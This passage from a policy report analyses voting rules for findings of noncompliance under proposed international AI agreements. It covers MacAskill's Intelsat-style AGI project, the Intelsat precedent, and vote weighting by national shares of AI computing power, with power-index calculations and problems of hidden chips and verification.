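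The appendix, a treaty in plain English, has a longer list of major decisions. It includes "enforcement of Intelsat for AGI's agreements" (Intelsat for AGI is the project's working name) and decisions on whether a non-member is in good standing. A finding of noncompliance would therefore be a major decision. But the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes and omits the founders' separate majority.

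Under either version the United States could not be found in breach over its own objection, because all the other members together would have at most 48 per cent of the vote. China's position would be far weaker. MacAskill would encourage it to join but does not make it a founder, presuming that the United States would refuse. If China joined and voted with every other non-founder, they would hold 33 per cent, a third of a percentage point too little to block a finding that all nine founders supported (own calculation), so China would need at least one founder on its side. If China stayed out, it would have no say in whether it was in good standing, and losing that status would shut it out of all AI-related trade.

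#### When two-thirds is no safeguard

The note doesn't address a problem with the company shares. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, or if nobody had bought it yet, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The United States would have 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds and enough to make major decisions alone under the appendix. If the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing did not carry votes either, the US share would be 78 per cent, and other governments would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points on sale before the United States needed anyone's support (own calculations).

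The drafters could avoid this by counting the threshold against all equity, with or without votes, or by keeping the main text's rule on founders. The founders' majority would then be the only real check on an American finding against someone else, since four of the nine founders could block it. Similarly, when the IMF suspends a member's voting rights, removing those votes from the total changes who can block a decision.

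MacAskill defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility. The United States dominates AI economically and politically, and he thinks the most likely alternative to his project is one that the United States controls outright. A majority on ordinary matters makes the project acceptable to the American government and allows quick decisions, while the special rule limits American power over the most important decisions. He admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but he doubts that a broader group could get any say.

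MacAskill also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, relying more on engineering than on votes. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States. All of them would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. If the technology allows, each founder would keep part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. MacAskill says these measures guard against American defection, such as seizing the data centres once AGI exists.

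A kill switch that any founder could use would be a stronger check than a finding of noncompliance. New Zealand could not outvote the United States, but it could turn off the machines. It might not dare to, though, and the switch might not work after American forces had entered the building. The plan doesn't require a founder to establish a breach first, so, as with Protective Actions, a state acting on bad information could do enormous damage before anyone had checked its claim.

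### The Intelsat precedent

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that began building a worldwide system of communications satellites in 1964. The United States was the only founder that could then launch such satellites, and other governments joined partly because they could not build a system themselves. Votes were allocated by investment, so Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with 61 per cent. The terms prevented its share from falling below half as new members joined.

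The Americans still could not decide important questions alone. A proposal on these needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held, or 73.5 per cent at the outset. The western European members together had about 30 per cent and could block a proposal (own calculation). MacAskill's requirement of a majority of founders similarly forces the largest shareholder to find partners.

The 1964 terms were provisional, and the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, were less favourable to the United States. Investment shares now followed each country's use of the system, and no member of the Board of Governors could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it had invested. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. Because of the second option, even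 a member at the 40 per cent cap needed three others to block a decision, much as a large state in the Council of the European Union does today.

The permanent agreement also let the Assembly of Parties find that a member state had broken the agreement and treat it as having withdrawn. Each state had one vote in the Assembly, whatever its investment, and decisions of substance needed two-thirds of those present and voting. The United States, the largest investor, had the same vote on a finding as the smallest member. MacAskill's appendix puts enforcement under the equity votes instead, so it is less strict with the leading state on findings than its own model was.

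Intelsat never tested this clause against the United States. In November 1984 President Reagan decided that private satellite systems competing with Intelsat were in the American national interest. The agreement required members only to consult Intelsat about such plans, and the Assembly could respond only with recommendations. The first competitor, PanAmSat, launched its satellite in 1988. Many members disliked the policy, but it was not clearly a breach. A strong state usually prefers a lawful way round an agreement if one exists.

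MacAskill also borrows the idea of provisional terms. A definitive treaty would replace his no later than five years after AGI arrives, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. At Intelsat the delay helped the other members, whose traffic and technical skills had grown by the time they renegotiated. In an AGI project, delay could instead help the dominant state, which might need its partners far less if the project succeeded. The partners could then rely on the promise to renegotiate only as far as kill switches and divided model weights let them enforce it.

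The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by founding a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, and gave every member one vote. WAICO's equal votes are a familiar choice for a great power seeking partners outside an American-led system. Such a founder loses little influence by granting equal votes when the other members depend on it.

Other proposals would weight votes without tying them to investment. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, has proposed that governments negotiate an AI treaty with votes weighted by population and gross domestic product. If the two counted equally, China would have about 17 per cent of the world's votes and the United States about 15 (own calculation). Neither could block a finding alone under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. These weights would reflect economic size much more closely than the ability to build advanced AI, so they would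 protect the states most likely to be accused less than votes weighted by computing power would.

The table compares how the four texts would treat a finding against each country, assuming that every member votes, that the accused may vote, and that all of the equity in MacAskill's plan carries votes.

| | WAICO | The book's draft | Scher and colleagues | MacAskill's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on a finding | One per member, but no procedure for findings | One for each of 15 Council members | United States and China only | By equity |
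| Threshold | Consensus, then two-thirds | Majority | Consensus | Two-thirds of votes (main text adds six of nine founders) |
| Could the United States block a finding against itself? | Not a member | With seven allies | Alone | Alone |
| Could China? | With twelve allies | With seven allies | Alone | With at least one founder, if it joined |
| Restraints that need no finding | None | Protective Actions | Inspectors' refusal of training runs, Protective Actions | Kill switches, divided model weights |

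### Where governments stood in late 2026

In September 2026 twenty countries and the European Union called for an international body that could verify compliance with rules on AI. Verification is easier to agree on than voting rules, since a government can accept inspectors without deciding who would vote on their reports. The United States has opposed even an international verification body. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A body in which eight states could condemn the United States would be a clear example of such control. MacAskill's project might avoid this objection, because Washington would control most of it.

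China has put its effort into WAICO, but even some of the states closest to it have not signed. According to Sytnik, seven of the eleven members of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, have signed, while India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have not. She thinks India might join if WAICO proved truly multilateral and gave its members real influence over decisions, which gives China a reason to keep members' votes equal.

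Some governments are trying to belong to both camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance, in June 2026 and became a founder of WAICO, a Chinese organisation, the next month. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states which also join WAICO may lose their place in Pax Silica. The warning is only a draft, but it matters for any future vote on a finding. Power indices assume that governments vote freely, and a government that would lose access to one side's technology by voting against it can hardly do so. If most members were in that position, the result would depend on how many states each camp had recruited, which is what Gromyko complained about in 1946.

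The United States and China have discussed AI mainly in private. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In late September 2026 the two governments announced a new AI dialogue, which The Business Times interpreted as a pragmatic effort to set limits on a technology war. They also planned a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further exchange by November.

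The arrangement looks somewhat like the Executive Council proposed by Scher and colleagues, because two governments take part, either can raise a concern, and neither can outvote the other. But the arrangement has no inspectors, technical staff or limits on training. American and Chinese officials would have to agree on a limit before either side could accuse the other of exceeding it, though the incident channel would at least give them somewhere to discuss the evidence.

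## The rules applied to shares of AI computing power

An AI agreement that copied the IMF's method would need to weight votes by something other than money. The obvious candidate is computing power, the combined speed of the chips that train and run AI systems. Both MIRI drafts define their limits by it, and chips are easier to count than skill or data. But countries' shares of computing power are much less equal than IMF quotas or the populations of EU members, and rules that work tolerably in those bodies produce odd results when one member has most of the weight.

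### Country shares in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, made a newer estimate by using customs records and production data to work out where chips had gone. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, as of October 2026 the United States had 72 per cent of all computing power supplied since 2022 and China had about 10 per cent, including the chips that China makes itself.

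The first estimate covers large installations that researchers could identify, and the second covers deliveries of chips, so the difference between them does not necessarily mean that China's share has fallen by a third. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures of the first kind as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, estimates China's total in two further ways, by counting the chips it could have obtained and by working back from what its AI models need. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in May at around 20 million, which would give China 14 per cent. But ChinaTalk included chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, which it then thought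 made up more than a third of China's total. Without them, China's share drops to about 9 per cent, close to Epoch AI's figure (own calculations). ChinaTalk doesn't expect its number to be accurate much beyond the right order of magnitude.

The unit of measurement matters as much as the method. China received 18 per cent of the world's supply of chips, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, but many of those chips were slow. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, which uses data from Stanford University's AI Index, lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. A treaty that allocated votes by number of data centres would rank China fourth among these countries, even though it probably has more computing power than any country except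 the United States.

### A body of seven members

Suppose an agreement has seven members. The leader has 75 per cent of their computing power, the runner-up has 15, and five small members have 2 each. The first two shares follow the 2025 estimates, and the rest is divided equally to keep the arithmetic simple. The table lists the members whose yes votes would carry a finding if the accused voted no. All figures for this body are this report's own calculations.

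| Rule | Finding against the leader | Finding against the runner-up | Finding against a small member |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | Any four others | Any four others | Any four others |
| Votes by computing power, simple or two-thirds majority | Impossible | Leader alone | Leader alone |
| Votes by computing power, 85% | Impossible | All six others | Leader and runner-up |
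| 55% of states with 65% of computing power | Impossible | Leader and any three small members | Leader and any three others |
| Square-root votes, simple majority | All six others | Leader and any one other | Leader and any one other |
| Votes capped at 40%, simple majority | Runner-up and any three small members | Leader and any three small members | Leader and runner-up, or either of them and three small members |
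| Separate majorities of the two largest and of the rest | Impossible | Impossible | Leader, runner-up and any three small members |

When votes are proportional to computing power, the state with the largest share decides every vote at any threshold up to 75 per cent, whether or not the others attend. Under most of the newer figures it can still meet a two-thirds threshold alone, since 72 per cent is more than two-thirds.

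At 85 per cent, the threshold that gives the United States its veto over the IMF's most important decisions, members other than the leader begin to affect the outcome. There are 33 winning coalitions. The leader and the runner-up both belong to 32 of them, and the other consists of the leader and all five small members. Counting swings gives the leader 48 per cent of the Banzhaf power, the runner-up 45 per cent and each small member about 1.4 per cent. By this measure, the runner-up has nearly as much power as the leader with a fifth of its computing power. The two differ more as accused states. The leader can block a finding alone, but the runner-up needs one small member to vote with it, because the other six members together hold exactly 85 per cent.

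The third weighted rule copies the double majority of the Council of the European Union. Four states must agree, and together they must have 65 per cent of the computing power. The leader's share meets the second condition by itself, and no group can meet it without the leader, so the condition in effect requires the leader's consent. The runner-up's 15 per cent share never affects the result, so it has the same Banzhaf power as a member with 2 per cent of the computing power. Each has 9.8 per cent of the total Banzhaf power, and the leader has 41 per cent.

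The EU tempers this by requiring that at least four states oppose a proposal before it can be blocked on population. In a body of seven, a proposal with four supporters has at most three opponents, so under the same minimum the computing-power count could never block it, and the rule would amount to one vote per state. A minimum of two opponents would suit seven members better. The leader would then need one ally to block a finding, and a finding against the leader would need the support of all six other members.

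Square-root votes reduce the leader's share from 75 to 44 per cent, but it still wins with the support of any one of the six other members. It therefore has 84 per cent of the Banzhaf power. Any threshold above 56 per cent gives it a veto. The formula for the threshold at which power best matches square-root weights gives 61.6 per cent for the EU and 75.5 per cent here, so adopting this supposedly fair threshold would make the leader immune from findings of noncompliance.

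The square root also loses its justification when applied to chips, because Penrose based it on a citizen's chance of deciding a national vote, which falls with the square root of the population. Drafters could choose it only as a convenient way to narrow the gap between members, and other formulas would do that equally well. With cube roots, for example, the runner-up and any four small members could carry a finding against the leader.

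#### Who gains from a cap

A cap on votes, like the one in the coffee agreements, changes the outcome here only if the excess goes to other members. If the leader is capped at 40 votes and the excess is cancelled, it holds 40 of the remaining 65 votes and still decides alone. In the table row for this rule, the excess goes to the other six members in proportion to their computing power, which gives the runner-up 36 per cent of the votes and each small member 4.8 per cent.

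Under this cap the runner-up has as many swings as the leader, and each has 26 per cent of the Banzhaf power. A leader whose main rival was the runner-up would find this hard to accept, because most of the votes it gave up would go to that rival. Dividing the excess equally would be easier for it to accept. The runner-up would then have about 21 per cent of the votes and each small member about 8. A finding against the leader would need the runner-up and four of the five small members, while a finding against the runner-up would need the leader and two small members, so the leader would remain somewhat better protected.

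The last rule in the table, which requires separate majorities, gives the same Banzhaf shares as the proportional cap, 26 per cent for each of the two large members and just under 10 per cent for each small one. But the two rules have very different effects on an accused state. Under the cap, the leader's power to prevent action is 0.5, and the runner-up can convict it with the votes of three small members. Under separate majorities, the leader's power to prevent action is 1, so it can block any finding against itself.

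### When the accused may not vote

Barring the accused state from voting removes the leading state's veto if the treaty also recalculates the threshold from the remaining votes. In several cases, though, this gives the decision to the accused state's chief rival.

| Rule | Leader barred: who can carry a finding | Runner-up barred: who can carry a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by computing power, simple majority | Runner-up alone | Leader alone |
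| Votes by computing power, 85% | Runner-up and any four small members | Leader alone |
| 55% of states with 65% of computing power | Runner-up and any three small members | Leader and any three small members |
| Square-root votes, simple majority | Runner-up and any two small members, or any four small members | Leader alone |
| Votes capped at 40%, simple majority | Runner-up alone | Leader alone |
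| Separate majorities of the two largest and of the rest | Runner-up and any three small members | Leader and any three small members |

Without the leader, 25 points of computing power remain, and the runner-up has 15 of them. It can decide alone because it has more than all the small members combined. China may not be in that position. On Epoch AI's estimate, excluding the United States would leave 28 points, of which China had about 10, so China would need allies with more than 4 points to find against the United States. But nobody knows whether China actually has more than the other remaining members combined.

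Barring accused states from voting also weakens the runner-up much more than the leader, even though the rule applies to every accused state. At an 85 per cent threshold, the runner-up can normally block a finding against itself with one ally. If it is barred from voting, the leader can condemn it alone, because the leader has 88 per cent of the remaining computing power. If the leader is accused and barred, a finding against it still needs the votes of the runner-up and four small members.

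The cap also works badly unless the treaty reapplies it after removing the accused. If the leader is barred from voting and the runner-up is then also capped at 40 per cent, the runner-up needs the support of one small member to pass a finding, and the five small members can pass one without the runner-up.

Only the double majority and the separate majorities prevent either large member from convicting the other by itself, because both rules also require a number of states to agree. This improves on the two-country council that Scher and colleagues propose, where barring the accused would leave its rival as sole judge. But convicting the largest member would still require the second-largest member's consent, so the two could protect each other if both preferred to cheat.

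### A separate majority of capable states

A treaty could avoid weights by giving each state one vote and requiring majorities among both the capable states and the rest. The number of capable states then matters more than anything else about them. If there are *n*, a majority fails when *n*/2 of them, rounded up, vote no. An accused capable state can therefore block a finding alone only if there are one or two capable states.

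The table gives the number of allies and a rough measure of how hard convictions would be. The measure assumes that each capable state other than the accused has an 80% chance of voting yes, independently of the others (own calculations).

| Capable states | Allies the accused needs to block | Other capable states that must vote yes | Chance of a majority if the accused votes | Chance if the accused may not vote |
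|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Not possible | 0% | No one left to vote |
| 2 | None | Not possible | 0% | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 of 4 | 82% | 82% |
| 6 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 74% | 94% |
| 7 | 3 | 4 of 6 | 90% | 90% |

Excluding the accused doesn't change the number of yes votes needed when the group has an odd number of members. In a group of five, a finding takes three yes votes whether four or five states vote. In an even group, exclusion removes the vote that would have tied the count. When the accused votes, adding a fourth member to a group of three makes a finding harder, because all three other states must agree instead of two.

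Real governments do not vote independently, and in a small group their alliances will often decide the outcome in advance. Suppose the capable states are the United States, China and South Korea. A finding against China would need the votes of the United States and its ally South Korea, while a finding against the United States would need South Korea to vote with China against the country that protects it. The same rule applies to all three, but only China is likely to be found noncompliant.

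China would presumably ask for a fourth member from among its own friends. With two members on each side, each side would again have a veto, as in a council of two. Separate majorities can protect accused states evenly and still allow findings only if some capable states belong to neither camp, and none of the formulas for the size of the group can create such states.

### Which states are capable

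Drafters would have to decide what makes a state capable, and the group changes a good deal with the answer.

| Criterion | Members suggested by current evidence | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of the world's computing power | United States, and China on some estimates | 1 or 2 |
| A substantial share of the computing power used to train leading models | United States, China | 2 |
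| Five or more notable AI models in 2025 | United States, China, South Korea | At least 3 |
| An essential role in making the most advanced chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan, perhaps China | 5 or 6 |

China's share of AI computing power is almost exactly at the threshold set by the first criterion. Epoch AI puts the share at about 10 per cent, while Banyan Hill, citing the same research, puts it just under. If China fell short, the United States would be the only member of the group, and no finding against any state could pass without American consent. China would have no corresponding protection. A tenth of a percentage point would decide whether China qualified, although nobody trusts the estimate to be accurate to within several points.

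Counting leading models gives a slightly firmer answer. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated training computation in notable models by August 2026. A threshold based on the number of models would be lower. La Nación reports that the AI Index lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. But a model's size is a better indicator of danger than its inclusion in a list of notable models, and an expert panel would have to decide which models count as notable.

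Choosing members by their role in the chip supply chain brings in states that other measures leave out. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. South Korean firms supply much of the fast memory these chips use, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories depend on. In a group chosen this way, China might be the only member not friendly to the United States. If the group had six members, the United States could block a finding with the support of two of its four friends, while China would have to win over two of those same four.

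Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it, so a treaty that made capable status depend on chip factories would have to decide who cast the vote attached to Taiwan's factories, which are the most important. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan as a customs territory. China seems unlikely to accept the same solution in a body that could vote on whether China had broken a security agreement.

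A loose version of the criterion could admit almost any state. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. It links companies based in Switzerland to nine positions but finds only one on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four are on Vietnamese territory. According to the report, neither kind of link shows that the government controls the activity. The UN's trade and development body identifies other candidates, including Chile and Peru as suppliers of raw materials and Malaysia and Mexico as leaders in final assembly (News, *AI-driven profits concentrated at top despite widespread global AI adoption*, 2026). Copper is necessary to AI, but mining it does not enable a state to build a dangerous model.

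Which states to protect should depend on what the treaty forbids. If only states that host large clusters can break a limit on training, only they need protection from unfair findings about training. Chip-making states have a different interest, since they could be accused of supplying chips to a secret project. A treaty might therefore use one group of states to judge breaches of the training limits and another to judge breaches of the chip sales rules, but it would then have to settle which group judges a case involving both.

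#### Hosts, owners and users

Even hosting is an uncertain basis for assigning computing power to a state, because foreign companies can rent the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, largely because Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips could rent time on them there. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, predicted that this share would reach 24 per cent by the end of 2026 and 31 per cent by the end of 2027, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026).

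ChinaTalk estimates the rented share of the large clusters that can train the most advanced models at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the world total kept growing at its recent pace after May, that would be 3 to 4 per cent of it in November (own calculation). In the body of seven, whoever received credit for those chips would gain nearly as many votes as two small members have. Most of the chips are in the Malaysian state of Johor, so the votes would go to Malaysia under a rule based on hosting and to China under a rule based on use.

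The choice also determines which state is accused. If a Chinese laboratory exceeded the training limit using chips in Johor, Malaysia would be the accused state under a treaty that held hosts responsible. Malaysia might not know what its tenants were doing, and its position would resemble that of Nauru and Tonga, which answer for the conduct of mining companies they do not control. China could then vote on the case as a third party.

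Counting by owner gives a third answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced a count by company, and a later analysis found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are American, but not all their chips are in the United States. Several countries and companies could claim a single site, such as Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. According to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026), the Emirati firm G42 is building the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips.

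Hosting is probably still the best basis. A host can admit inspectors, cut the power and seize the machines, which neither the owner's government nor the user's can easily do across a border. But hosting would give votes to states with little influence over how firms use the chips. It would also leave out some states that matter for other reasons, such as South Korea, which would count as AI-capable by its models or its memory chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists South Korea, along with Australia and Italy, among the American allies with no major publicly known AI clusters in operation.

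#### One member's control over another's votes

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. Chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil would also generally need a licence. ChinaTalk doubts that the government will enforce the rule firmly, but estimates that for each tenth of China's rented computing power the rule blocked, China's growth in large clusters would be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

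If votes followed computing power, such a rule would lower other members' votes as well. If the United States refused chip export licences, Malaysia's share would fall under a treaty that counted computing power by host country, and China's would fall under one that counted it by user. China cannot easily replace the chips itself, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The United States could therefore change the votes through its own trade policy, without asking any other member, whereas the IMF's largest member can delay a change in votes by withholding its consent.

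### Hidden chips

Weighting votes by computing power requires a count of everyone's chips, and a state planning a breach would have reason to hide some. Smuggling has already made the count uncertain. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China by tracking their diversion from lawful buyers and their resale within China. Its combined range through the end of 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all computing power in China. The range is equal to 1.5 to 8 per cent of a world total of 20 million (own calculation). This uncertainty is about as large as the whole share of several small members.

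Under the 85 per cent rule, a much smaller error would change the outcome, because the runner-up's 15 per cent is just short of a veto. Suppose inspectors found that it had hidden chips equal to 1 per cent of the known total, and the weights were promptly corrected. Its share would rise to 15.8 per cent, the other six would fall to 84.2 per cent, and the runner-up could veto the finding that it had hidden the chips (own calculation). A treaty should therefore fix the weights for any case as of a date before the alleged breach, or at least exclude undeclared chips.

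With that precaution, a state that hid chips would lose the votes that came with them. The loss would matter to a member with a middling share of computing power, but not to the leader, which would still have far more than half the votes after hiding many chips. It would also matter little to a state that already had enough allies to block a finding.

A secret project could also change the membership of the group of capable states. A state outside the group that built a large hidden cluster would lack the group's protection, which would help its accusers. But proof of the cluster would also show that the state belonged in the group. Admitting the state would turn a group of two into a group of three, and the original members would lose their vetoes. They might therefore prefer to understate the cluster's size or dispute that it existed.

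Finding such a cluster is a different task from checking a declared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates verifying that there are no hidden data centres from checking that known ones have accounted for their use. It describes six largely independent methods. Those that rely on chips or attached devices need substantial research before they can withstand a determined cheat. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence are more ready for use, but their success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

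Customs data can give a cruder warning. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling and would be a reason to ask questions, but it would be a poor basis for setting a state's votes to the nearest percentage point.

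Baker and colleagues suggest partly avoiding the problem by defining a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself. A refusal is easy to establish, like an unpaid contribution to the coffee organisation. This rule would not settle how many votes each member should have, but fewer findings would depend on a dispute over the number of chips.

### Shares that change within a year

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to the AI Index as reported by La Nación. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At those rates, between 60 and 70 per cent of all AI computing power is less than a year old (own calculation). A country's share therefore depends mainly on its most recent purchases, and the distribution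 of shares would be different a year after a treaty was signed.

In the body of seven, the leader's share would fall below two-thirds within twelve months if it received less than about 61 to 63 per cent of new chips (own calculation). It could then no longer pass a finding alone under a two-thirds rule, but it would keep its veto. According to Banyan Hill, the American share of each year's new computing power was about that low from 2022 to 2024, at 60 to 63 per cent, before rising to 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

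China's position may have changed even more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives it about 20 per cent of the performance in its data in early 2019, about 40 per cent in early 2022 and about 15 per cent in March 2025, though it cautions that the peak may reflect gaps in the data. A 40 per cent share would have given China a veto under both a two-thirds rule and a 65 per cent requirement, but with 15 per cent it would have needed allies under either. At the 85 per cent threshold, China would have needed only one small ally in 2025, while the 10 per cent in Epoch AI's newer estimate would require allies with more than 5 per cent.

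The next changes are hard to predict. Stargate UAE is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and ChinaTalk cites an expected total of 56 gigawatts of data centres in the United States by the end of 2026. If 56 gigawatts corresponded to the leader's 75 points, the finished campus would be worth nearly 7 points, more than three small members combined (own calculation, which ignores growth elsewhere and data centres that do no AI work). Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank countries by how profitable a new data centre there would be, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates come out on top. A one-year delay in getting projects running would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

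Drafters could update the weights each January, as the EU does. Reviews every five years, as at the IMF, would be far too infrequent. At recent growth rates, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about a hundredfold or more between reviews, so the chips counted in the old weights would make up 1 per cent of the total or less (own calculation). But frequent updates would let a government gain votes by buying chips, so an agreement meant to restrain the build-up would reward it. A limit on each member's total computing power would remove this reward only for members that had reached the limit.

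A list of capable states changes less often than a set of weights, because it changes only when a state crosses a threshold. Each change matters more, however, since going from two capable states to three ends both vetoes. The treaty could set a higher threshold for joining the list than for leaving it, for example 5 per cent of computing power to join and 3 per cent to leave, so that small revisions to the figures would not move a state on and off the list. It would also have to specify who applies the test. If the existing capable states applied it, they could protect their vetoes by never finding that another state had qualified.
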